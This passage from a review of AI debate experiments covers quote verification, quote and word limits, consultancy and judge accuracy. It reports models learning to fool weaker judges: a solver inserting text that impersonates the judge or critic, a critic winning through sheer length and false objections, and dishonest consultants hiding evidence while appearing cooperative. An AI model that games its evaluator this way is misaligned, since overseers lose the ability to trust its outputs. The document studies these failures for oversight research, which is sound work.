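To test how the labels on quotes affect the judge, the researchers took finished debates on 150 questions and changed only those labels. In some versions they removed the quote tags, and in others they marked one side's verified quotes as unverified. With the original prompt, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side lost its labels. They then changed the prompt to explain the quote system more explicitly and added advice for the judge to follow while reasoning. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes were labeled unverified and low when the honest debater's were.

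The quoted words were the same in these versions, so the judge was responding to the label itself. That makes invented quotes less useful to a liar, but it also means a copying error hurts an honest debater more. This harm seems to have been small with GPT-4-Turbo, which mostly quoted accurately. Among the cases that human judges got wrong, Khan and colleagues found an honest expert using unverified quotes in 3% of the consultancies and none of the debates.

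The weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, used more fake quotes, which the researchers defined as quotes of more than seven words with no resemblance to anything in the story. They also repeated themselves more. The strongest debaters tended to use long verified quotes, and Khan and colleagues think GPT-4-Turbo's accurate quoting is probably one reason it was more persuasive. But GPT-4-Turbo is also better at most other things, so this doesn't show that longer quotes win more debates.

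Some of the difference came from how the researchers improved their debaters. Drafting several arguments and keeping the most persuasive, or revising a draft after criticism, increased the number of verified quotes for every model they tested. The software checked the quotes in each draft before the scoring model read it, so the scoring model could favour drafts whose quotes had passed.

These findings come from 2023 models. *Research Update RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy* argues that most published debate experiments with language models use old, weak models. A current judge may need less prompting to distrust an unverified quote, and repeating the test with swapped labels would be an easy way to check.

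### Quotes without arguments

To test how much the quotes contribute, Khan and colleagues also ran debate and consultancy in three versions, in which the experts could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played both the judge and the experts, with best-of-16 for the experts.

In both protocols, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone. Adding quotes raised its accuracy, and showing only the quotes raised it much further.

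The researchers conclude that free prose helps the debater defending the wrong answer. An expert who can only quote has to find real sentences that seem to support a false conclusion. With prose, they can also invent events between the quoted passages, give a character a false motive, or explain away the opponent's evidence. An honest expert can use prose too, but needs it less because the right passages already support the right answer. Accuracy was lower in the debates with prose, which means the dishonest debater won more often.

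The amount of quoted text may explain part of the result. In the standard protocol, quotations count toward the word limit, so argument leaves less room for them. If the quotes-only experts had the same allowance, they could fill all of it with text from the story. A 7,000-token story has roughly 5,000 words and a typical debate has about 600, so a debate made up entirely of quotes could show the judge around 12% of the story. The judge might then do better because it had read more of the story, even if the prose wasn't misleading. A fairer comparison would fix the amount of quotation and add or remove only the prose.

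The single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Its human judges did slightly worse when they read arguments alongside the excerpts, but they could also open the story, so they depended less on the arguments and excerpts.

Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments even though accuracy was higher with quotes alone, because they thought the combination was more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models. A bare list of quotes can be hard to follow for someone who doesn't know the characters, and the debaters' prompt asked them to begin with context for a reader new to the story. Prose also lets a debater object that the opponent's quote comes from a liar or describes a dream. Without it, the debater would have to quote the surrounding text and hope the judge notices. But the researchers ran this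 comparison only with a model judge, so it's unclear whether people would find quotes alone too difficult.

Khan and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Perez and colleagues in which the debaters wrote no prose and could only extract statements from a text. The pixel game works on the same principle, since each move reveals a piece of evidence that the liar can't falsify.

### How much of the story debaters reveal

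In the study with the clearest quote limit, by Michael and colleagues, each debater could quote up to 250 characters a turn. The judge's screen highlighted verified quotes in yellow and listed them in the order they appear in the story. The list gave judges some of the context that a label lacks. For example, if a debater claimed that one event caused another, the judge could see whether the passages came in the right order.

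Two debaters could reveal 500 characters a round. The average story had 27,700 characters, so the most they could reveal in a round was

500 / 27,700 ≈ 1.8%

They used less than this. Human debaters quoted 362 new characters a round over an average of 2.7 rounds, or about 980 characters in total (3.5% of the story). A consultant, who had the same 500 characters to use alone, quoted 402 a round over 4.0 rounds, or about 1,610 in total (5.8%). The table also includes this calculation for GPT-4.

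| Protocol | New quotation per round (limit 500) | Mean rounds | Share of story revealed | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 362 | 2.7 | 3.5% | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 402 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 3.8 | 1.7% | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 4.2 | 2.6% | 80% |

With human experts, consultancy showed the judge more of the story than debate did, but judges were less accurate. Quotations made up about 40% of what consultants wrote, compared with 27% for debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to trust a consultant's claims, so the consultant has to keep producing evidence. A debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent has a chance to refute it and can't, even if no quotation supports it.

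These results don't show that quotations made judges less accurate, because unsure judges asked for more evidence and kept the session going. Difficult sessions would therefore have produced more quotation even if every quote helped. The four rows also show no consistent relationship between quotation and accuracy, since GPT-4 debaters quoted the least and their judges ranked third. The comparison does show that more genuine evidence can't make up for having only one person choose it.

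### Whether the limit was too tight

On average, human debaters used 72% of their quote allowance. This suggests that the limit wasn't a serious obstacle, but the average doesn't show how often debaters reached it. The average would also be 72% if they used all 250 characters in 72% of turns and none in the rest.

A limit of 250 characters allows about 45 words, which is too few for some passages. One quotation in a transcript published by Radhakrishnan, who set no limit, has 67 words and more than 400 characters. Under the rules used by Michael and colleagues, a debater would have had to cut it or spread it over two turns. A consultant could have shown the whole passage at once because a consultant, as the only speaker, got the allowance of two debaters. This gave consultants slightly more freedom to quote a long passage in context.

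Michael and colleagues chose the limit after trying longer and shorter ones in their pilot debates. They don't report judge accuracy for the alternatives, and they expect that other kinds of questions may need other limits.

A higher quote limit would probably have changed little for GPT-4 debaters, because they used less than 40% of the one they had. They quoted about 195 characters a round, of which only 127 were new. Repetition made up 35% of what they quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges said it was difficult to get new quotes out of the model, and they rated its evidence 2.2 out of 5, against 2.5 for human debaters.

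### Poor choices of evidence

The mistaken verdicts also help show whether debaters lacked room for evidence or chose it badly. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had used evidence poorly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. The honest debater often left out a quote from the story that clearly supported the correct answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 46% of the debates that their judges got wrong, or about 11 of 24. Even people who had read the story and had competitive debating experience missed important passages.

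Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues got 12% of debates wrong. Poor use of evidence affected about two-thirds of these, or about 8% of all debates. If better quotes had corrected all of these errors, accuracy would have risen from 88% to 96%. That is an upper bound, because many of these debates had other problems too, and a more skilled honest debater would normally face a more skilled opponent.

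The honest debaters often seem to have had enough room. They repeated quotes from earlier rounds, and could have replaced them with better ones of the same length. The researchers had also tried to help debaters choose better quotes. Debaters listed possible quotes in their scratchpads before they wrote, and the critics used in some versions looked for evidence the debater had missed. But the model that chose among the sixteen drafts hadn't read the story, so it couldn't detect that all sixteen had left out the best passage.

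Khan and colleagues think finding better quotes for the correct answer would also help in longer debates, where weaker model judges became less accurate. A debater who has already used the best passages it found can only repeat them or turn to worse ones. On this view, extra rounds would help an honest debater more if it could keep finding new evidence.

However, the error labels can't fully separate errors caused by bad choices from those caused by a tight limit. A debater who overlooks a passage would get the same label as one who leaves it out for lack of space. The researchers also knew the correct answer when they reviewed these debates, which made the decisive passage easier for them to spot than it was for a debater who had to anticipate what would convince the judge.

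A higher quote limit is more likely to help when the correct answer is difficult to demonstrate with quotes, a less common problem that appeared in 26% of the mistaken debates Khan and colleagues reviewed. Some answers depend on a pattern across the story, such as a character slowly losing confidence, and a debater might need six short passages to show it. A higher limit would help less in the 14% of mistaken debates where the answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text, since no passage states what the judge needs to know. The two groups may overlap, because a debate could have several labels.

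More quotation also gives the judge more to read. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Adding passages to those debates might have made such arguments even easier to miss.

### Evidence that a consultant leaves out

In consultancy, the main problem is evidence that the judge never sees. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In the later study by Khan and colleagues, the figure was 74%. Verifying quotes does not help, because every quote the consultant shows can be genuine.

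The judge also can't learn much from a lack of contrary evidence. An honest consultant has none to show and a dishonest one is hiding it, so both may give the same reply when the judge asks. Advice for dishonest consultants from the feedback sessions run by Michael and colleagues included saying that the text contained no evidence for the other answer and appearing cooperative if the judge became suspicious.

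The judges developed their own tactics. They asked consultants to extend a quote so they could see the surrounding sentences, which is the most direct way to counter a passage taken out of context. They described a story in which the other answer was true and asked the consultant to disprove it. They asked for passages, sometimes chosen at random, from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned. They also asked for one block from the beginning and one from the end that together filled the 500-character limit.

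Random requests are a slow way to find a hidden passage. Suppose the decisive evidence is 200 characters long and the judge asks for a block of 250 characters from a random place in an average story. The chance that the block touches the evidence at all is about

(250 + 200) / 27,700 ≈ 1.6%

With two blocks a round for four rounds, the chance rises to about 12%. Doubling each block to 500 characters would raise it only to about 18%. An opponent who has read the story can go straight to the passage and needs only one quote.

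This is why a quote limit probably does less harm in debate than in consultancy. The honest debater can use a small allowance to quote whatever the other side left out, while a consultancy judge has to use it for searching. Nobody has tested this prediction. A test would require running both protocols with a small allowance and a large one.

### Studies that leave the limit untested

None of the debate experiments covered here, including those from 2025 and 2026, varies the limit on the number or length of quotes while holding the rest of the protocol fixed. The comparison by Khan and colleagues measures only the effect of having quotes.

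The 2023 experiment at Anthropic comes closest to showing what debaters do without a quote limit. Radhakrishnan let them quote as much as they liked and planned to add a penalty if they started copying out the whole text. They didn't start doing so, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training, although they were learning to write whatever the judge found most convincing. Each debater wrote only one argument and never saw the other's, so debaters might still quote more in a longer debate where both sides are short of evidence.

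The trained judge in that experiment was right 77.7% of the time after 50 training steps, up from 73.1% at the start. A judge that saw only the question and answers stayed near 67%. These figures show that the debaters' arguments and quotes were useful together, but the experiment had no version with limited quotation for comparison.

Later studies varied other factors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* mainly compared trained and untrained models, and its judge again saw the story only through quotes the debaters chose. Elasky and colleagues removed speeches, but their judge could always see the whole problem.

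Experiments on length and rounds usually change the amount of quotation too, so they can't isolate the effect of quotation. Raising the quote limit while keeping the turn length fixed can leave less room for argument. A debater who uses all 250 characters of quotation in a 750-character turn has 500 left for argument. With a quote limit of 500, the same debater could have as few as 250 left. If judges became more accurate, the cause could be either the extra evidence or the shorter argument.

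An experimenter could avoid this by setting separate limits for argument and quotation. Each debater could get 500 characters for argument and either 0, 125, 250 or 500 for quotes, with the number of rounds fixed. A second experiment could fix the quote allowance at 250 characters and compare one long passage with five short ones. Long passages would make it harder to quote a sentence out of context, while short ones would let a debater show a pattern across the story.

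The experimenter would also need to separate the effect of the quote limit from the effect of the debaters' skill at choosing quotes. Debaters would choose their own quotes in one version, and in another, someone who knew the correct answer would give the honest debater the best passages that fit within the limit. If accuracy rose sharply with the supplied passages but barely changed with the size of the limit, training debaters to find evidence would be more useful than letting them quote more.

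## Whether the findings hold for other tasks, judges and trained debaters

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions about short stories that the judge can't read, and from models released in 2023 and 2024. Most of those experiments used debaters that were prompted, but not trained, to win. Limits that work under those conditions may not work for mathematics problems, newer judges or debaters that have learned through training what persuades their judge.

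### Tasks that the judge can see in full

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, using three rounds and 150 words a turn throughout. They sampled 128 questions from each set and reduced every question to two answers. Three sets included a text that the judge could not see: a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA in which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation, and QuALITY. Five had no hidden text. Four of these covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics and formal logic, and the fifth was the ordinary GPQA. The ninth set included images, which the judge could also see.

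Both debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which picked the most persuasive of four drafts for each turn. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the hidden-text tasks, debate beat consultancy, and every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone. But all four did best when they read the article themselves.

On tasks without a hidden text, debate still beat consultancy but was not clearly better than a judge answering alone. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone, GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Of these two, only GPT-3.5 improved significantly, and its result would not remain significant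 after correcting for the four judges tested. On the image questions, debate and the unaided judge did not differ significantly.

When the judge can't see the story being debated, every genuine quote gives the judge information, even if the debater's argument is misleading. When the judge can see the whole problem, the debaters can help only by reasoning about it, and the judge has to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, all on questions with no hidden text. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In six of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited that.

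These mistakes differ from those on QuALITY, where the honest debater had most often used evidence poorly. A higher word limit might help a debater who left out the decisive passage, but it is less likely to help a judge who read the right objection and ignored it.

Kenton and colleagues also cut debates and consultancies from three turns to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. The cut removed two-thirds of the words and all the replies, so neither the extra words nor the replies seem to have mattered much for these models. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate, but add that debaters trained to win might learn to use later rounds better.

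On these other tasks, all five debaters in the tournament had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the correct answer. This advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's skill, although it had in Khan and colleagues' experiments on QuALITY. On tasks without a hidden text, stronger debaters barely changed the judge's accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that could choose its own answer. It chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would have matched those figures. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with this consultant than with a debate in which one side chose its answer. Judges were much better at catching the model's wrong choices in debate, but they also rejected more of its correct ones.

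### Quote limits when there is nothing to quote

A quote limit controls how much of a hidden text reaches the judge, so it has no such role in tasks where nothing is hidden. Kenton and colleagues left the quotation system out of their prompts for these tasks, so the 150-word limit applied only to argument. Such tasks are better for testing length by itself, since a longer turn doesn't reveal more of a story. But Kenton and colleagues varied only the number of turns, which also changed the total number of words.

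The closest substitute for a quote is a claim the judge can check in one step. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic could name an input on which a program fails. For ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, the critic could point to a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. A protocol could limit the number of such checks per turn, but counting words would be a poor way to do it, because a failing input may be only a few characters long, yet a judge who can't run the program may need pages of working to confirm that it fails.

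Quote verification may still be useful when the judge can see the whole text. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic invented quotations from a solution that the judge could read in full, and the weakened judge often believed them. Software could have flagged these quotations without limiting how much the critic quoted. GPQA would be a good dataset for testing quote verification on both hidden and visible text, because the same questions exist with and without a hidden explanation.

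### Code debates before non-programmers

New York University researchers asked non-programmers to judge debates about code, so that the judges would lack expertise rather than access to information. The judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. Each of the two pilots had five participants, four questions, and ten sessions each of debate and consultancy. Participants could search the web but opened less than one site per session on average.

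As described earlier, judges got 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates right, mainly because the models argued badly for wrong answers. One consultant, assigned to defend the claim that the text "Hello world" contained a sentence beginning with "I", appealed to the function's abstract and metaphorical meaning. Another said that 14 was less than 5. Some judges also worked through the easier functions themselves, which defeated the purpose of choosing people who couldn't program.

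For the second pilot, the researchers used harder problems and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception, so they removed every instruction to mislead. They also gave the dishonest debater a record of the program's execution that another copy of the model had altered to support the wrong answer. The dishonest arguments improved only slightly, and the honest debaters also made mistakes on the harder problems.

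The team doesn't consider this a negative result for debate. A judge who was right 95% of the time with a consultant who lied half the time was at little risk of being deceived. Such unskilled lying would also undermine any test of length, turn or quote limits with these debaters. Another round would usually favour the honest side, but only because the dishonest debater would contradict itself as it continued to argue.

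### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues, whose October 2026 study used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, addressed debaters' reluctance to lie in another way, by requiring each debater to argue its specific claim as part of a general position. The researchers expected that without this rule the two models would drift towards the same truthful position in different words. In one example, a debater had to argue that the United States spent the 1970s researching supersonic passenger flight and then gave up, and support this by maintaining that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The opponent argued that the country had banned such flights, which limited an existing market.

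The 100 pairs of claims covered ten subjects, including mirror life, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. In each of three turns, both debaters wrote up to 100 words at the same time, so the judge read at most 600 words. Carro and colleagues chose the 100-word limit to hold people's attention. They asked judges for a verdict before and after the debate, which shows how much each judge's view changed.

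People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people. At that size, the margin of error on the 57.6% would be about ten points either way, so accuracy after the debate was not clearly better than guessing. Judges in the debate group also started below 50%, so if they had dropped their first opinions and guessed, accuracy would have risen to 50%, accounting for more than half of the measured gain.

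Carro and colleagues also gave debates to eight language models. The table shows the results for people and for six of these models when the researchers had not told the model to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | no |
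| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, though not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly with consultancy, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Every model in the table was more accurate before the debate than people were after it, although the study's title contrasts people with "weaker AI models". The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. People knew much less and had more to gain. To make the models start from false beliefs, the researchers wrote those beliefs into the models' instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1%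 to 8.1%. The researchers also instructed the judge to argue from its assigned perspective, so it may sometimes have kept a false answer because it was following instructions.

All judges had the same word limit and number of turns, so the experiment shows that judges differ under those limits, but not what effect the limits had. A 300-word turn might have helped GPT-5.2 and lost the human judges' attention, or the other way round. Repeating the debates at two lengths with both kinds of judge would test whether 100 words suits people better than models.

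Carro and colleagues based part of their design on an earlier experiment by Rahman and colleagues (2025), who used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People usually have stronger opinions on these subjects than on mirror life. Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved on consultancy by about 4 to 10 percentage points, and that model judges given human-like personas outperformed both people and ordinary model judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, model judges with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as people. Both studies found that debate helped people on factual questions with no hidden story. But they compared protocols and judges, so neither shows how long a debate on a contested claim should be.

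### When the critic knows more than the judge

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models without training any of them, and the results give a clearer idea of when debate helps a model judge. The proposer wrote an answer, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and both then made two simultaneous speeches. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer alone. The table gives the change in macro-F1, the score introduced earlier that penalises a judge for agreeing with everything.

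| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

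The two small changes are not significant. In both pairs, the critic was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the proposed answer. In the other three pairs, the critic was better, and the judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's. The judge improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers, and the rate at which it accepted them fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

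The judge also had to check what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of consultancies but only 16% to 31% of debates. In debates, it seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead. The judges in the three successful pairs nearly always checked.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can't establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. Still, the pattern suggests that before adjusting a limit, researchers should check whether the critic is better than the judge at identifying wrong answers. If it isn't, a longer speech won't add anything useful. Debate gave the two unsuccessful pairs no improvement, with or without rebuttals.

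### Debaters trained to win

Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts doesn't always predict the effect of training. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that selecting from four drafts made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive without making its judge significantly more accurate. The same year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training the debaters raised judge accuracy on QuALITY by about four percentage points. The gain doesn't show whether the debaters got better at finding quotes or at explaining them.

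The main evidence on length comes from the August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which Alice solved mathematics problems and Bob criticised her solutions. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles, and a weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

In preliminary runs, Bob had no word limit. His critiques grew much longer during training, and he soon won on almost every problem. When that happens, correct and incorrect solutions receive nearly the same reward, so Alice has little reason to prefer the correct ones. Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's success to the judge's verbosity bias, and they think debate training leads players to fool the judge unless something restricts them.

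They then limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, but set no word limit on Alice's first solution. The prompt stated Bob's limit, and he lost reward in proportion to how far he exceeded it. Unlike discarding long drafts, this penalty gives the debater a reason to learn brevity.

To see whether Alice was learning mathematics or learning to fool the judge, they compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key, which they didn't use for training. They measured the agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

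MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, TN is the number of incorrect answers it rejected, FP is the number of incorrect answers it accepted, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejected. A score of 1 means every verdict was right, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

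When Alice trained without a critic, this score fell steadily. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by the time training was 30% complete she did so in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob under a word limit, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the answer key itself supplied the reward. Debate therefore recovered

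(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The difference of two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, while without Bob it declined.

The three word limits gave similar peak accuracy and learning curves. Each limit had only one run, so modest differences could have gone unnoticed. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. The evidence for having some word limit on the critic is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

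It also doesn't show why the unlimited critiques worked. A longer critique may persuade because of its length, or because it raises more false objections than the judge can check. Adding harmless padding to a short critique, as in the LLMBar test described earlier, would distinguish these explanations. A length bias does the most damage when only one side gets extra length, as in the preliminary runs, where Bob could lengthen his critique and Alice could not reply.

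A limit can also do harm. Kenton and colleagues say that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error clearly. They also tried splitting Alice's solution into numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one step at a time. In this version, which had no critic, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster, perhaps because following the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics. The result counts against the hope that short statements are easier to judge, but it is little evidence about short statements that an opponent can attack.

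Training did not give the honest side an obvious advantage in persuasion. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing Alice's solution. Bob improved only slowly, even though another version of the training showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to move from its first impression. In the main experiment, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for winning, and late in training he rarely conceded.

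Other training experiments have had more trouble with the judge. In one that Kenton and colleagues discuss, with a Qwen3-30B-A3B debater, answers became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in the prover-estimator protocol, which was designed to keep debates short without rewarding obfuscation. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they describe their results as a case of misaligned incentives.

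The word limits in the Gemini experiment may reflect the weakness of its judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could allow longer, more detailed critiques without being fooled, but they have not yet repeated the unlimited runs with a stronger judge.
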